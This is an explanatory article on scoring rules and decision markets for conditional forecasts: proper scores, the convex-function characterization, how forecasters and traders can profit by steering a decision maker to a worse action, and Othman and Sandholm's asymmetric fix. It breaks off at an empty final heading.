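# Scoring rules and markets for forecasts that choose actions

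## Scoring rules, conditional forecasts and outcomes nobody observes

Scoring rules and decision markets are methods of paying for forecasts. A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's pay from the probabilities they reported and what then happened. In a decision market, traders bet on what would follow from each of several possible actions, and a decision maker uses the closing prices to choose among them. The study of scoring rules came out of weather forecasting in the mid-twentieth century. Decision markets date from the 1990s, and computer scientists and economists have worked out most of the theory of their incentives since 2010.

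A forecast that guides a choice is harder to pay for than a weather forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy and wants to know how likely each is to make a profit. If the company builds the solar plant, nobody learns what the wind farm would have earned, so the forecast about wind can't be checked. The company is the decision maker, the party that receives the forecasts, takes one action and pays. The forecaster may be a person, a trader or a program. A forecaster paid for accuracy may earn more from a false report than from a true one, because the report can steer the company towards one plant or the other.

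### Why honesty pays when the weather is the subject

Write p for the reported probabilities, ω for the outcome that occurs and S(p, ω) for the pay. A forecaster whose real belief is q, and who reports p, expects to earn

S(p, q) = Σ q(ω) S(p, ω),

which is the pay in each outcome weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks that outcome is. The rule is proper if reporting p = q gives the highest expected pay, and strictly proper if every other report gives less. The difference matters: as Chen and colleagues point out, a flat fee of $5 is proper, since honesty does as well as anything else, but it gives nobody a reason to be accurate.

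The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. In one common form it is

S(p, ω) = 2p(ω) − Σ p(ω′)²,

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. (Some authors subtract 1, which leaves the incentives alone.) Ruberry (2013), in *Prediction Markets*, explains strict properness with a meteorologist who thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and the arithmetic for that belief is short. A report of r for rain earns 4r − 2r² − 1 if it rains and 1 − 2r² if it stays dry. Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives an expected score of

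0.58 − 2(r − 0.7)².

The honest report scores 0.58 on average. Hedging to 50% or exaggerating to 90% scores 0.50. Claiming that rain is certain scores 0.40, because it scores 0.18 more than the honest report on a wet day but 1.02 less on a dry one, and three days in ten are dry.

Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose the meteorologist earned the probability given to whatever happened, so that a 70% report pays 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 otherwise. A forecaster who is 70% sure of rain and reports r expects to earn 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1, and so does best to report that rain is certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give this linear score as an example of an improper rule with intuitive appeal.

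The other standard choice is the logarithmic score, log p(ω), which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. Up to scale and added constants, it is the only strictly proper rule for three or more outcomes in which the score depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that happened. A forecaster who assigns probability zero to an event that then occurs scores minus infinity, so Chen and colleagues leave the logarithmic score out of their definitions. With its sign reversed, it is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), much of the recent statistical literature also treats scores as losses to be minimized, so readers moving between papers have to check the sign.

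### The convex function behind every proper score

One theorem covers all of these rules. John McCarthy stated a version in 1956 and Leonard Savage another in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved it in a general and rigorous form. Leaving aside some technical conditions about infinite scores, a scoring rule is proper exactly when there is a convex function G (one whose graph curves upward like a bowl) such that

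S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p) · (q − p),

where g(p) is the slope of G at p, or a subgradient, the substitute for a slope where G has a corner. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, with no flat stretches along which two beliefs could share a tangent.

Plotting G as a bowl-shaped curve over the possible beliefs about rain, from 0 to 100%, shows how the formula works. A forecaster who reports p picks the line tangent to the curve at p, and their expected pay is the height of that line at their true belief q. Tangents to a bowl-shaped curve never rise above it, so no report has an expected pay higher than G(q), and only reporting q achieves it.

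The converse of the theorem also holds, and *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) explains why. For any fixed report, expected pay is an average weighted by the belief, so it plots as a straight line against the belief. Under a proper rule, the honest forecaster's expected pay at each belief is the height of the highest line there. The maximum of a set of straight lines is convex, so the honest forecaster's expected pay is a convex function of the belief.

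G(q) is therefore the honest score, which is the score a forecaster who believes q expects from reporting q. For the quadratic rule, it is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the logarithmic rule, it is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

| Belief that it will rain | Honest quadratic score | Honest logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.61 |
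| 90% | 0.82 | −0.33 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

Under both rules, an honest forecaster expects a higher score when their belief is far from 50% than when it is close to 50%. (Under an asymmetric proper rule, G can be lowest away from 50%.) Someone who forecasts rain in a desert will therefore outscore an equally skilled colleague in a changeable climate. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations. Meteorologists have tried to correct for this by rescaling each forecaster's average against that of a reference forecast, but the resulting "skill scores" are generally no longer proper.

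None of this changes the incentive to be honest for a forecaster whose question is assigned. A meteorologist may expect a worse score than a colleague in the desert, where the weather is easier to predict, but can't change the weather in either place.

### The assumption that the report changes nothing

The tangent-line argument assumes that the belief q stays fixed as the report p varies. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) states that proper scoring rules reward honest reports "assuming predictions cannot influence outcomes". The paper's example of a failure is a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, which readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Such a forecast is a performative prediction, meaning that it changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. When q depends on p, the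 forecaster's choice of p determines both the tangent line and the point q at which it is evaluated, so the proof no longer applies.

The standard theory also assumes that forecasters are risk-neutral and care only about the fee. Failures of these assumptions are easier to correct, at least in theory. For instance, paying forecasters in lottery tickets instead of cash can deal with risk aversion.

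Advice to a decision maker breaks the main assumption in a different way from the bank run. Even if the forecaster in the energy example has no power over the wind or the electricity market, the report influences which plant the company builds, and therefore which forecast can be checked against a result. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on rewarding advice given in ordinary language, states that "the advice changes the observation process".

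### A table with one row per action

A forecaster who advises on a choice has to supply a conditional forecast for each option, that is, a probability distribution over outcomes given that the decision maker takes that action. Together these make a table, with actions as rows and outcomes as columns. Chen and colleagues give this one for the energy company:

| | Profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
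| Wind | 2/5 | 3/5 |

Each row adds up to 1 because it describes a complete possible future, but the columns don't have to. If the company trusts the table and cares only about making a profit, it will build solar.

A decision rule is a function that turns a reported table into a choice. The most natural is the max rule, which always takes the action with the best reported forecast. A decision rule may also choose at random, for example picking solar with probability 0.9 and wind with probability 0.1. It has full support if every action has a probability above zero whatever the forecaster reports. Chen and colleagues assume that forecasters know the rule before they report, just as an adviser usually has a fair idea of what the client will do with the advice.

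Pay now has to come from a decision scoring rule, a scoring rule for forecasts that help to choose the action whose outcome is then observed. In the general version the formula can use the reported table P, the action a, the outcome ω and the probabilities R(P, a) with which the decision maker was going to take each action. A forecaster who believes the table Q and reports P expects

Σ R(P, a) Q(a, ω) S(R(P), a, P, ω),

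summed over actions and outcomes. In the weather formula the report appeared only inside the score. Here it also appears in the weights, because R(P, a) is the chance that the company takes action a after reading P. A report that makes the score worse in every row could still raise the total by shifting weight between rows.

### Paying a crowd for improvements

A decision maker with several advisers must also decide what to do when they disagree. Statisticians have looked for formulas to merge several people's probabilities into one distribution, with mostly discouraging results. Betting markets produce a single price, but they need enough people willing to bet on the same thing at the same time. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, the economist Robin Hanson (2003) combined scoring rules with betting markets in the market scoring rule.

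The sponsor of the market posts an opening forecast. Anyone may replace the current forecast, and when the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. Suppose a market on rain uses the quadratic score and opens at 50%, then one trader moves it to 70% and a second moves it to 90%. If it rains, the three forecasts score 0.50, 0.82 and 0.98, so the first trader gains 0.32 and the second gains 0.16. If it stays dry, the forecasts score 0.50, 0.02 and −0.62, so the first trader loses 0.48 and the second loses 0.64. Each trader has to put down a deposit that covers their largest possible loss.

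Honesty carries over from the single forecaster with almost no extra argument. A trader cannot alter the previous forecast, so the amount subtracted is fixed, and whatever maximizes the trader's own score maximizes the difference. With two outcomes and the quadratic score, a trader with belief q who finds the market at r expects to gain 2(q − r)² by moving it to q. Somebody who already agrees with the market expects nothing. (The argument covers one trade at a time. A trader who plans to come back later may gain by misleading the others first, even in an ordinary prediction market.)

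The sponsor's total payment stays small because the payments to and from successive traders cancel. In the rainy case the sponsor pays 0.48, the final score minus the opening one, and would pay the same if a hundred traders had moved the forecast from 50% to 90% in small steps. For conditional forecasts, *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that under the logarithmic version, a bet on one event given a second event does not change the market's probability for the second event. No other market scoring rule has this property when there are three or more possible states.

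### Hanson's markets in what would happen

Hanson had already proposed markets in conditional forecasts in *Policy Markets*, a web page of April 1996. He asked readers to imagine bets on whether the United States would go to war that would be "called off" if voters did not re-elect Bill Clinton, and a second set that would be called off if they did. The odds in the first market estimate the chance of war under Clinton, and the odds in the second estimate the chance under somebody else. Voters can treat the difference as advice.

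He also described a way to run such bets without refunds. One asset pays $1 if Clinton wins and war follows, and another pays $1 if Clinton wins, whether or not war follows. If the first trades at a tenth of the price of the second, the implied chance of war given a Clinton victory is 10%. If Clinton loses, both assets are worthless, and a trader who swapped one for the other neither gains nor loses by the swap.

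In his October 1999 talk *Decision Markets*, Hanson (1999) applied the scheme to gun control and crime, school vouchers and test scores, and a company's share price with and without its chief executive. An article of the same title, published that year, is the usual reference for the proposal. Chen and colleagues restate it in terms of scoring rules. In their version, one strictly proper market opens for each action, and the decision maker acts on the final prices. The market for the action taken is then settled and the others are voided, so nobody in them wins or loses anything. Thirty years to the day after the web page, Hanson wrote in *My Best Idea* (2026) that organisations had begun to try the idea only in the last few years.

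Voiding preserves the incentive to report honestly when traders cannot influence the decision. Suppose the company will build solar with some fixed probability, whatever a trader in the solar market does. The trader's expected payment is then the ordinary expected market score times that probability, since a voided market pays nothing. Multiplying every possible payment by the same positive number does not change which report is best, so the trader reports honestly. But the company set up the market in order to act on its prices, so a trader who moves a price may also change the probability. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which the last trader makes money by lying for this reason.

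When a decision maker chooses one of ten actions, the forecasts for the other nine are never tested. Under Hanson's scheme those nine score zero whatever their values, and other scoring rules can do little better if the forecast alone determines the choice. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that, in that case, a proper score can depend on the forecasts for the other actions only through their effect on which action is taken. A false forecast for one of those actions therefore doesn't directly lower the forecaster's score, but it may change which action is taken and therefore the score the forecaster can expect by being honest. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes the energy company's table expects to score 0.56 from the solar row and 0.52 from the wind row. The company wants the plant that is more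 likely to make a profit, while the forecaster expects a higher score from the plant whose probability of profit is further from 50%. Solar meets both criteria in this table, but the scoring rule doesn't guarantee that one plant will.

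## One forecaster and a rule that always takes the best-looking action

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published the first analysis of these incentives, *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, in 2010, eleven years after Hanson's article. They studied a simple case in which one forecaster advises one decision maker, who has a finite list of actions and cares about a single event, such as whether a new plant makes a profit. The forecaster reports a probability of success for each action. The decision maker then chooses an action using a deterministic decision rule, one with no element of chance, and pays the forecaster after seeing whether the action succeeded.

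Most of their results concern the max rule. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extended the analysis to more than two outcomes and to decision rules that choose at random.

### Why no score rewards honesty about every action

Suppose Ann believes the solar plant would make a profit with probability 2/3 and the wind farm with probability 2/5. Ben agrees with her about solar but gives wind only 1/5. Under the max rule, either table would lead the company to build solar. The score may depend on anything in the report, including the row for wind.

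Ann can report her own table or Ben's. Either way, the company builds solar, which she thinks has a 2/3 chance of making a profit. If the score is strictly proper, her own table must have the higher expected pay. Ben chooses between the same two tables. He also gives solar a 2/3 chance, since he and Ann disagree only about a wind farm that nobody will build, so he calculates the same two expected payments. But for Ben, strict properness requires his table to have the higher expected pay. These requirements can't both hold, so the score isn't strictly proper.

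The argument needs only two tables that lead to the same action and agree about that action but differ elsewhere. Every deterministic rule has such a pair. With two actions, let each probability of success be 0, 1/2 or 1, which makes nine possible tables. A rule without such a pair could choose each action for at most three tables, one for each probability that the action might have, which covers only six of the nine. Therefore no deterministic decision rule has a strictly proper score. Chen and Kash prove the same for any random rule that sometimes excludes an action and ignores some change in the forecast for it. The argument does not apply to rules with full support, because the company might then test any row of the table.

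### Honesty about the action taken

A company about to build a solar plant may not mind much if the wind forecast is wrong, as long as solar really is the better choice and the solar forecast is accurate. Othman and Sandholm therefore set a weaker standard, quasi-strict properness. A score meets it for a given decision rule if no false table has a higher expected pay than the true one, and any table that misstates the forecast for the action it leads the company to take has a lower expected pay.

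The definition has to allow for ties. A forecaster who gives each plant a 50% chance can report 40% for solar and 50% for wind. The company then builds wind, the forecast for wind is honest, and the expected pay is the same as for a fully honest report. Chen and Kash noticed that Othman and Sandholm's original definition treated this case as a failure of the scoring rule, so even the rule Othman and Sandholm had designed to meet the definition did not meet it. The version above is Chen and Kash's correction, which requires honesty only about the action that the report leads to.

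This standard restricts the score most tightly at the point where the decision rule switches from one action to another. A forecaster whose belief lies exactly there must expect the same pay for an honest report under either action. Suppose instead that, at the switch, the expected score for an honest report were 0.05 higher with wind than with solar. A forecaster whose belief lies just on the solar side could then misstate the table slightly so that the company builds wind. The small misstatement lowers the expected pay only slightly, while the change of plant raises it by almost 0.05, so the forecaster gains by lying.

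Suppose one formula scores every action, and an honest forecaster's expected score rises with the action's probability of success. Two actions then give an honest forecaster the same expected score only when they are equally likely to succeed, so the decision rule may switch between them only where their reported probabilities are equal. Chen and Kash report Othman and Sandholm's condition in this form, and the max rule satisfies it.

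### Steering to the worse action

Many standard scores fail even this weaker test when the company uses the max rule. In Othman and Sandholm's example, put here in terms of the energy company, the forecaster believes that solar has a 0.5 chance of success and wind a 0.25 chance, and the company pays by the logarithmic score. If the forecaster tells the truth, the company builds solar. The forecaster expects

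0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5 = −0.301

in base-10 logarithms. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells the example with a specific lie, in which the forecaster gives solar a 0.2 chance and reports honestly on wind. The company now builds wind, and the forecaster expects

0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.244.

Adding 1 to every payment leaves the forecaster's incentives unchanged and gives Othman and Sandholm's figures, about 0.70 for honesty and 0.756 for steering the company to the worse plant. The forecaster gains less than 0.06 in score by halving the company's chance of success.

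The company never builds the solar plant, so no later event shows that the forecast was a lie. A forecaster who did this in a hundred similar cases would have a good record, because the company would take a hundred actions with a forecast of 25% and about 25 of them would succeed.

Not every lie helps the forecaster, though. Overstating wind at 0.51 would also lead the company to build it, but the company would then see the result of the action the forecaster had lied about. The expected pay from that report is 0.694, slightly less than from an honest one.

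### The honest score minus a penalty

The example follows from a general formula. For any proper score, Gneiting and Raftery define the divergence d(p, q) as the expected pay that a forecaster who believes q gives up by reporting p. It is never negative, and under a strictly proper score it is zero only when p = q. On the bowl-shaped graph, it is the gap at q between the curve and the line touching it at p. For the quadratic score with two outcomes, it is 2(p − q)², the amount subtracted from 0.58 in the meteorologist's case. For the logarithmic score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

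Now let a be the action that the company takes after reading the report. Write q_a for the forecaster's true belief about that action and p_a for the reported one. If the company scores the forecast for a with an ordinary proper score, the forecaster's expected pay is

G(q_a) − d(p_a, q_a).

The first term is the honest score for the action taken, and the second is a penalty for misreporting that action. Reports about the other actions affect the forecaster's pay only by helping to determine which action a is taken.

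A weather forecaster can only reduce the penalty, but an adviser can also change the first term by changing the action. The adviser's highest possible expected score from an action b is G(q_b). The adviser therefore looks for the action with the highest G among those they can get the company to take while forecasting that action honestly, and reports whatever is needed about the others to get it chosen. Under the max rule, the adviser can get any action with a nonzero chance of success chosen by reporting a lower chance for every other action.

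The usual scoring rules give an honest forecaster the highest scores when the outcome is nearly certain, so the forecaster gains most by bringing about the action whose result is easiest to predict, whether or not that result is good. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* illustrates this with traffic. If jams on Route A are hard to forecast, the forecaster can announce a terrible jam there, so that all the cars take the more predictable Route B. The forecaster then scores well for an accurate forecast about Route B, and the false forecast about Route A is never tested because no cars go that way.

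The incentive to recommend a worse action can be very strong when there are many possible outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a forecaster who names the action to take and is paid by the quadratic score. The best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. An honest forecast for the best action has an expected score of 1/m, and one for the bad action scores 1. With ten outcomes, the forecaster expects to be paid ten times as much for recommending the bad action.

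Under the max rule, the forecaster never needs to lie about the action the company takes. Under other decision rules, lying about that action can be worthwhile too. Suppose a company takes the hard-to-predict action whenever the forecast for the easy one is close to the truth. The forecaster then has to misstate the forecast for the easy action to get it chosen, and will do so if the gain in G is larger than the penalty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* uses such cases to prove that no ordinary scoring rule, except a constant one, stays proper for every way a report might influence the choice, so a score for advice has to be fitted to a particular decision rule.

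### Why a symmetric score cannot work

The quadratic and logarithmic scores in their usual forms are symmetric. Swapping the labels "success" and "failure" in both the forecasts and the results would leave the payments the same. An honest forecaster who gives an action a 25% chance of success therefore expects the same pay as one who gives it a 75% chance, and in general G(q) = G(1 − q).

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score is quasi-strictly proper under the max rule. The decomposition helps show why. Suppose the forecaster believes and reports that every action but one is sure to fail. The company takes the remaining action whatever positive probability the forecaster gives it, so the forecaster is in the same position as a meteorologist. Quasi-strict properness then requires the score for that action to be strictly proper in the ordinary sense, so G is strictly convex. Every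 action must also have the same G, because the max rule switches between two actions where their probabilities are equal, and an honest forecaster's expected pay must be the same for both actions at that point.

Now return to the beliefs 0.5 for solar and 0.25 for wind. Since 0.5 lies halfway between 0.25 and 0.75, strict convexity gives

G(0.5) < ½ G(0.25) + ½ G(0.75) = G(0.25),

where the last step uses symmetry. The forecaster expects more from an honest forecast about wind than from one about solar, and can get the company to build wind by understating solar. The same thing happens under any symmetric score, so swapping the logarithm for another symmetric formula doesn't help.

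If two actions have probabilities of success x and y, with x the larger, the worse action is further from 50%, and so has the higher expected score for an honest forecast, exactly when x + y is less than 1. An adviser therefore has no incentive to steer the choice to the worse action when the options are a 90% prospect and a 70% prospect, but does when both are long shots. Suppose a drug company is choosing between a compound with a 30% chance of passing its trials and one with a 10% chance. Under the quadratic score, its adviser expects 0.58 from reporting honestly and 0.82 from understating the better compound's chances so that the company picks the other. Organisations often want outside forecasts for choices like this.

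A symmetric score still has an advantage, which is Hudson's reason for wanting one. Its designer can write it without deciding how good each outcome is. An asymmetric score has to include some of the decision maker's preferences. That is easy when the only outcomes are profit and loss, but it may be hard when there are hundreds of possible outcomes and nobody has ranked them.

### An asymmetric score that works

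Othman and Sandholm found that the max rule does have quasi-strictly proper scores. In the simplest, the forecaster who reports probability p for the action taken receives

2p − p² if it succeeds, and −p² if it fails.

A forecaster whose true belief about that action is q expects

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The honest score is q² and the penalty for misreporting is (p − q)². Because q² increases as q goes from 0 to 1, the forecaster's ranking of the actions by honest score matches the company's ranking by chance of success.

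The proof works for any number of actions. If a report leads the company to take action b, the forecaster's expected score is q_b² − (p_b − q_b)². This is less than q_b² unless the forecast for b is honest, and q_b² is less than the largest q² among the available actions unless b is one of the best actions. A forecaster who steers the company to a worse action therefore expects a lower score. Chen and Kash point out that this is more than quasi-strict properness requires, which is a penalty only when the forecaster misstates the forecast for the action taken.

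With beliefs of 0.5 and 0.25, the three scores compare as follows. The quadratic score here is minus the squared error, the form that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* uses for this example.

| Score | Expected pay for honesty (company builds solar) | Expected pay for understating solar (company builds wind) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, base 10, plus 1 | 0.70 | 0.756 |
| Minus the squared error | −0.25 | −0.19 |
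| 2p − p² or −p² | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Under the asymmetric score, the forecaster expects to earn four times as much by reporting honestly as by steering. Overstating wind at 0.51 earns even less, about −0.005 in expectation.

The new formula is closely related to the old one. Minus the squared error is −(1 − p)² when the action succeeds and −p² when it fails. Adding 1 to the first of these gives 2p − p², so the asymmetric score is minus the squared error plus a bonus of 1 for success. For a meteorologist, a bonus for rainy days would make no difference, because no forecast brings rain. For an adviser it changes the ranking of the actions. (Oesterheld and Conitzer read such scores as a sale of shares in the project, with the forecaster's report fixing how many to buy.)

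A bonus of 1 is the smallest that keeps the honest score rising as the chance of success goes from 0 to 100%. With a bonus of 0.5, the honest score falls until the chance of success reaches 25%, then rises. A forecaster who gave solar a 20% chance and wind a 5% chance would expect a score of −0.06 from solar and about −0.02 from wind, and so would steer the company to wind.

Othman and Sandholm's general recipe has the same structure. Let f(p) be the payment after a success and g(p) the payment after a failure. Two of their conditions, on the first and second derivatives of f and g, ensure that honesty maximizes expected pay when the action is fixed. Any smooth strictly proper score must meet similar conditions. The decision problem adds the requirement that the honest score, p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), increase with p. Symmetric scores violate this requirement.

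### Other decision rules

Chen and Kash extend the recipe to a whole family of decision rules. Their method starts with a strictly convex function h that measures how desirable an action is, and the decision rule takes the action with the highest value of h. The largest of several convex functions is also convex, so it can serve as the honest score for the whole table, and its slope determines the payments. A company that wanted the plant most likely to fail could use the square of the probability of failure. Symmetric functions also have matching decision rules. If h is (p − 0.5)², the rule takes the action whose probability of success, p, is furthest from 50%. A forecaster with a symmetric score behaves as though the company wanted that action.

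The method also works for a company that favours one option. Suppose the company will build wind only if the reported chance for wind is more than ten percentage points above the chance for solar, perhaps because it already owns the land for the solar plant. Suppose also that it uses the p² score for both plants. If a forecaster who believes 0.50 for solar and 0.58 for wind reports honestly, the company builds solar and the forecaster's expected pay is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.40 for solar, the company builds wind and the expected pay rises to 0.336. Lying pays more because the honest scores for the two plants are unequal at the point where the company switches, and by the earlier argument they must be equal there.

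The company can remove the problem by adding 0.01 to every payment when it builds solar, and a further 0.2 if solar succeeds. The honest score for solar is then q² + 0.2q + 0.01, or (q + 0.1)², which equals the honest score for wind exactly when wind is ten points ahead. With the same beliefs, the forecaster now expects 0.36 from solar and 0.336 from wind, so it reports honestly on solar.

With more than two outcomes, the company needs to assign each one a value u, on a scale that starts at zero. Let U be the average of u under the reported forecast for the action taken. Chen and Kash propose paying the forecaster 2Uu − U² when an outcome with value u occurs. The expected payment for an honest forecast is U², so the forecaster wants the company to take the action with the highest expected value.

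Chen and Kash call this rule quasi-strictly proper, which is too strong when there are more than two outcomes. The payments depend on the forecast only through U, so a forecaster who is sure that an action will be worth exactly 1 could report an even chance of 0 or 2 and expect the same pay. The rule therefore rewards honesty only about the average. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this limit applies generally when the decision maker wants the highest expected value: a score that strictly rewarded accuracy about anything else, such as the spread of the results, would give the forecaster a reason to recommend the wrong action.

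### What the company does not learn

Even with two outcomes, the p² score gives the forecaster no incentive to report most of the table accurately. The forecaster who believes 0.5 for solar and 0.25 for wind expects 0.25 from reporting the true table, and expects the same from reporting 0.5 for solar and either zero or 0.49 for wind. As Chen and colleagues describe Othman and Sandholm's result, the company gets the best action and an accurate forecast for it, but the rest of the table may be inaccurate. If the forecaster maximizes expected pay, the company can also infer that wind has no more than a 50% chance, since otherwise the forecaster would have made wind look better than solar, but it can't tell whether wind is nearly as good as solar or hopeless.

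An indifferent forecaster may well tell the truth out of habit or pride. But a very small outside motive, such as wanting to help a friend in the wind business or to make the recommended plant look like the obvious choice, is enough to make the forecaster lie. The forecaster also has no reason to refine an estimate for wind once it is clear that solar is better.

Whether this matters depends on what the company wants the forecasts for. If it only wants to know which plant to build, the recommendation is enough. If it might build wind for some other reason, such as a cheaper loan, it needs to know how much it would lose by doing so, and the score doesn't reward the forecaster for getting the size of the gap between the two plants right. With three or more options, the forecaster also has no incentive to rank the runners-up correctly. If the solar plant then fails to get planning permission,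 the company can't safely choose the plant ranked second and has to ask for new forecasts with solar off the list.

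## Markets with many forecasters and the trader who acts last

A company that can't get a full set of accurate forecasts from one adviser might ask many forecasters instead. In an ordinary prediction market, anyone who sees a wrong price can make money by correcting it, so a separate market for each plant ought to keep both forecasts accurate. Marginal Revolution's *from prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) argues for Hanson's decision markets with an example from American politics. People bet on the Democrats' chances if the candidate Platner drops out, and get a refund if he stays. They only have to predict how the race would go if he dropped out, not whether he will.

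That is right as long as the trader can't affect Platner's decision, but in the energy company's markets the traders' prices determine the choice.

### Why the bonus for success disappears

The p² score gave a single forecaster the right incentive by adding a bonus of 1 for success to minus the squared error. A market pays a trader the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. If the plant succeeds, both scores include the bonus, so it cancels. A trader who believes q and moves the price from r to p expects

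(r − q)² − (p − q)²

if the company builds that plant, and nothing if it doesn't. The single forecaster's expected pay started from q², which is higher for the better plant. The trader's starts from (r − q)², which is higher for the plant whose price is further from the truth. Any other bonus that depends only on the plant and its result cancels in the same way.

A single forecaster knows how the company will respond to the report, but a trader's expected score can change after the trade, because later traders may lead the company to choose a different plant (Chen, Kash and colleagues, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*).

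### Talking down the better plant

Chen and colleagues give an example in which a company will build a solar or a wind plant, whichever has the higher final price. Market prices put solar's chance of making a profit at 2/3 and wind's at 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. Under the quadratic score, a trader who moves a plant's price from r to their true belief q expects to gain 2(q − r)² if the company builds that plant.

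| What the last trader does | Final solar price | Final wind price | Company builds | Trader's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/3 | 2/5 | Solar | 0 |
| Corrects solar | 1/3 | 2/5 | Wind | 0 |
| Corrects solar and cuts wind to zero | 1/3 | 0 | Solar | 2/9 |

If the trader honestly reports that solar is overpriced, the company builds wind. The solar market then gives refunds, and the trader earns nothing because they have added nothing to the wind forecast. If the trader instead claims that wind is sure to fail, solar stays in first place and the trader earns 2/9 for accurately correcting solar's price. The company then builds a solar plant with a 1/3 chance of making a profit instead of a wind plant with a 2/5 chance.

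A market with refunds therefore pays traders nothing for news that the leading option is worse than it looks if that news changes the decision, even though the company may need such news most.

A trader can also steer the choice without moving any price away from the truth. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) describes a lender with one loan and two possible borrowers. Market prices put their chances of repaying at 80% and 60%, while a trader believes the true figures are 90% and 89%. If the trader corrects both prices, the first borrower gets the loan and the trader expects to gain 0.02 under the quadratic score. If the trader corrects only the second price, the second borrower gets the loan and the expected gain is about 0.17.

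In both cases, another well-informed trader could repair the damage if the market stayed open. With wind at zero, a newcomer could raise it to 2/5 and expect to gain 0.32. The company would then build wind. The trader who had talked wind down would expect to lose 0.32 and would only get a refund on the trade that corrected solar. Talking down the better plant therefore makes sense only for a trader who can be fairly confident of trading last.

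### A false price that nobody corrects

Othman and Sandholm found a manipulation that can work even when other traders trade afterward. Suppose the energy company's true chance of making a profit is 0.8 with solar and 0.75 with wind. The market prices solar correctly at 0.8 but wind at only 0.2. An honest trader would raise wind to 0.75, but the company would still build solar and the trader would earn nothing.

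Now suppose the trader raises the wind price from 0.20 to just above 0.80, in a market where the price rises by one cent for every hundredth of a contract bought. Between 0.20 and 0.75, the trader buys 0.55 of a contract at an average price of 0.475. A full contract is worth 0.75, so the expected gain is 0.55 × 0.275, or about 0.151. Between 0.75 and 0.80, the trader overpays by an average of 0.025 on 0.05 of a contract, so the expected loss is about 0.001. The company builds wind, and the trader expects to make about 0.15 overall.

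Other traders who know the true chances can see that wind is overpriced, but they can't profit by correcting it. Selling wind until it falls to 0.75 would switch the company back to solar, and the seller would get a refund instead of a profit. Solar already has the right price, so there is nothing to earn there either. Othman and Sandholm conclude that the false price can survive an endless stream of well-informed traders. (A trader who was sure of being last could talk solar down and then earn the remaining 0.001 by correcting wind, but the company would still build wind.)

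They also proved that if the company uses the max rule, a trader can sometimes profit in this way under any pricing rule. In the example, correcting a price of 0.2 earns a substantial amount whether the true chance is 0.75 or 0.79, but the cost of pushing the price past the truth to 0.8 shrinks towards zero as the true chance approaches 0.8. So if the two plants are close enough in quality, the gain exceeds the cost under any strictly proper score.

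*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* proves that a decision market can be strictly proper only if its decision rule has full support. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) considers using markets to make governance decisions and still cites Othman and Sandholm's result as an obstacle.

### How much the company can lose

In the last example, the company gives up only five percentage points. Othman and Sandholm showed that a suitable pricing rule can limit the damage from overpricing. Under the quadratic score, the trader's gain and loss both depend on the square of the distance the price moves, so if wind starts out underpriced, overpricing it is profitable only when its true chance is closer to the solar price than to its own starting price. Since the starting price can't be below zero, this requires wind's chance of success to be more than half of solar's. For example, if solar has a 0.8 chance,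 a trader can't profit by overpricing a wind farm whose true chance is below 0.4.

Other scores give tighter limits. If the honest score is the tenth power of the probability, the same calculation shows that wind must have more than 90% of solar's chance. But traders then earn almost nothing for correcting the prices of long shots, so those prices may stay wrong.

These limits don't apply if the worse plant starts with the higher price. Suppose solar is correctly priced at 0.8, while wind is priced at 0.9 but has a true chance of 0.1. A trader gains by cutting wind's price to just above 0.8, but would earn nothing by cutting it to 0.1, because the company would then build solar. The company can reduce this risk by opening every market at a low price, though an overoptimistic trader could still raise a price too far. The limits also don't apply when the last trader underprices the better plant.

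With the logarithmic market maker, the automated trader based on the logarithmic score, overpricing the wind farm can be worthwhile even when it starts out underpriced. However poor the wind farm is, this holds if it has any chance of success and its starting price is low enough, because the expected gain from correcting a price grows without bound as the starting price approaches zero. If solar has a 0.8 chance of success and wind a 0.3 chance, a starting price of 1% for wind is low enough. With chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the starting price would have to be below about one in a billion, so the most extreme cases are unlikely to matter in practice.

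### What simulated traders learned

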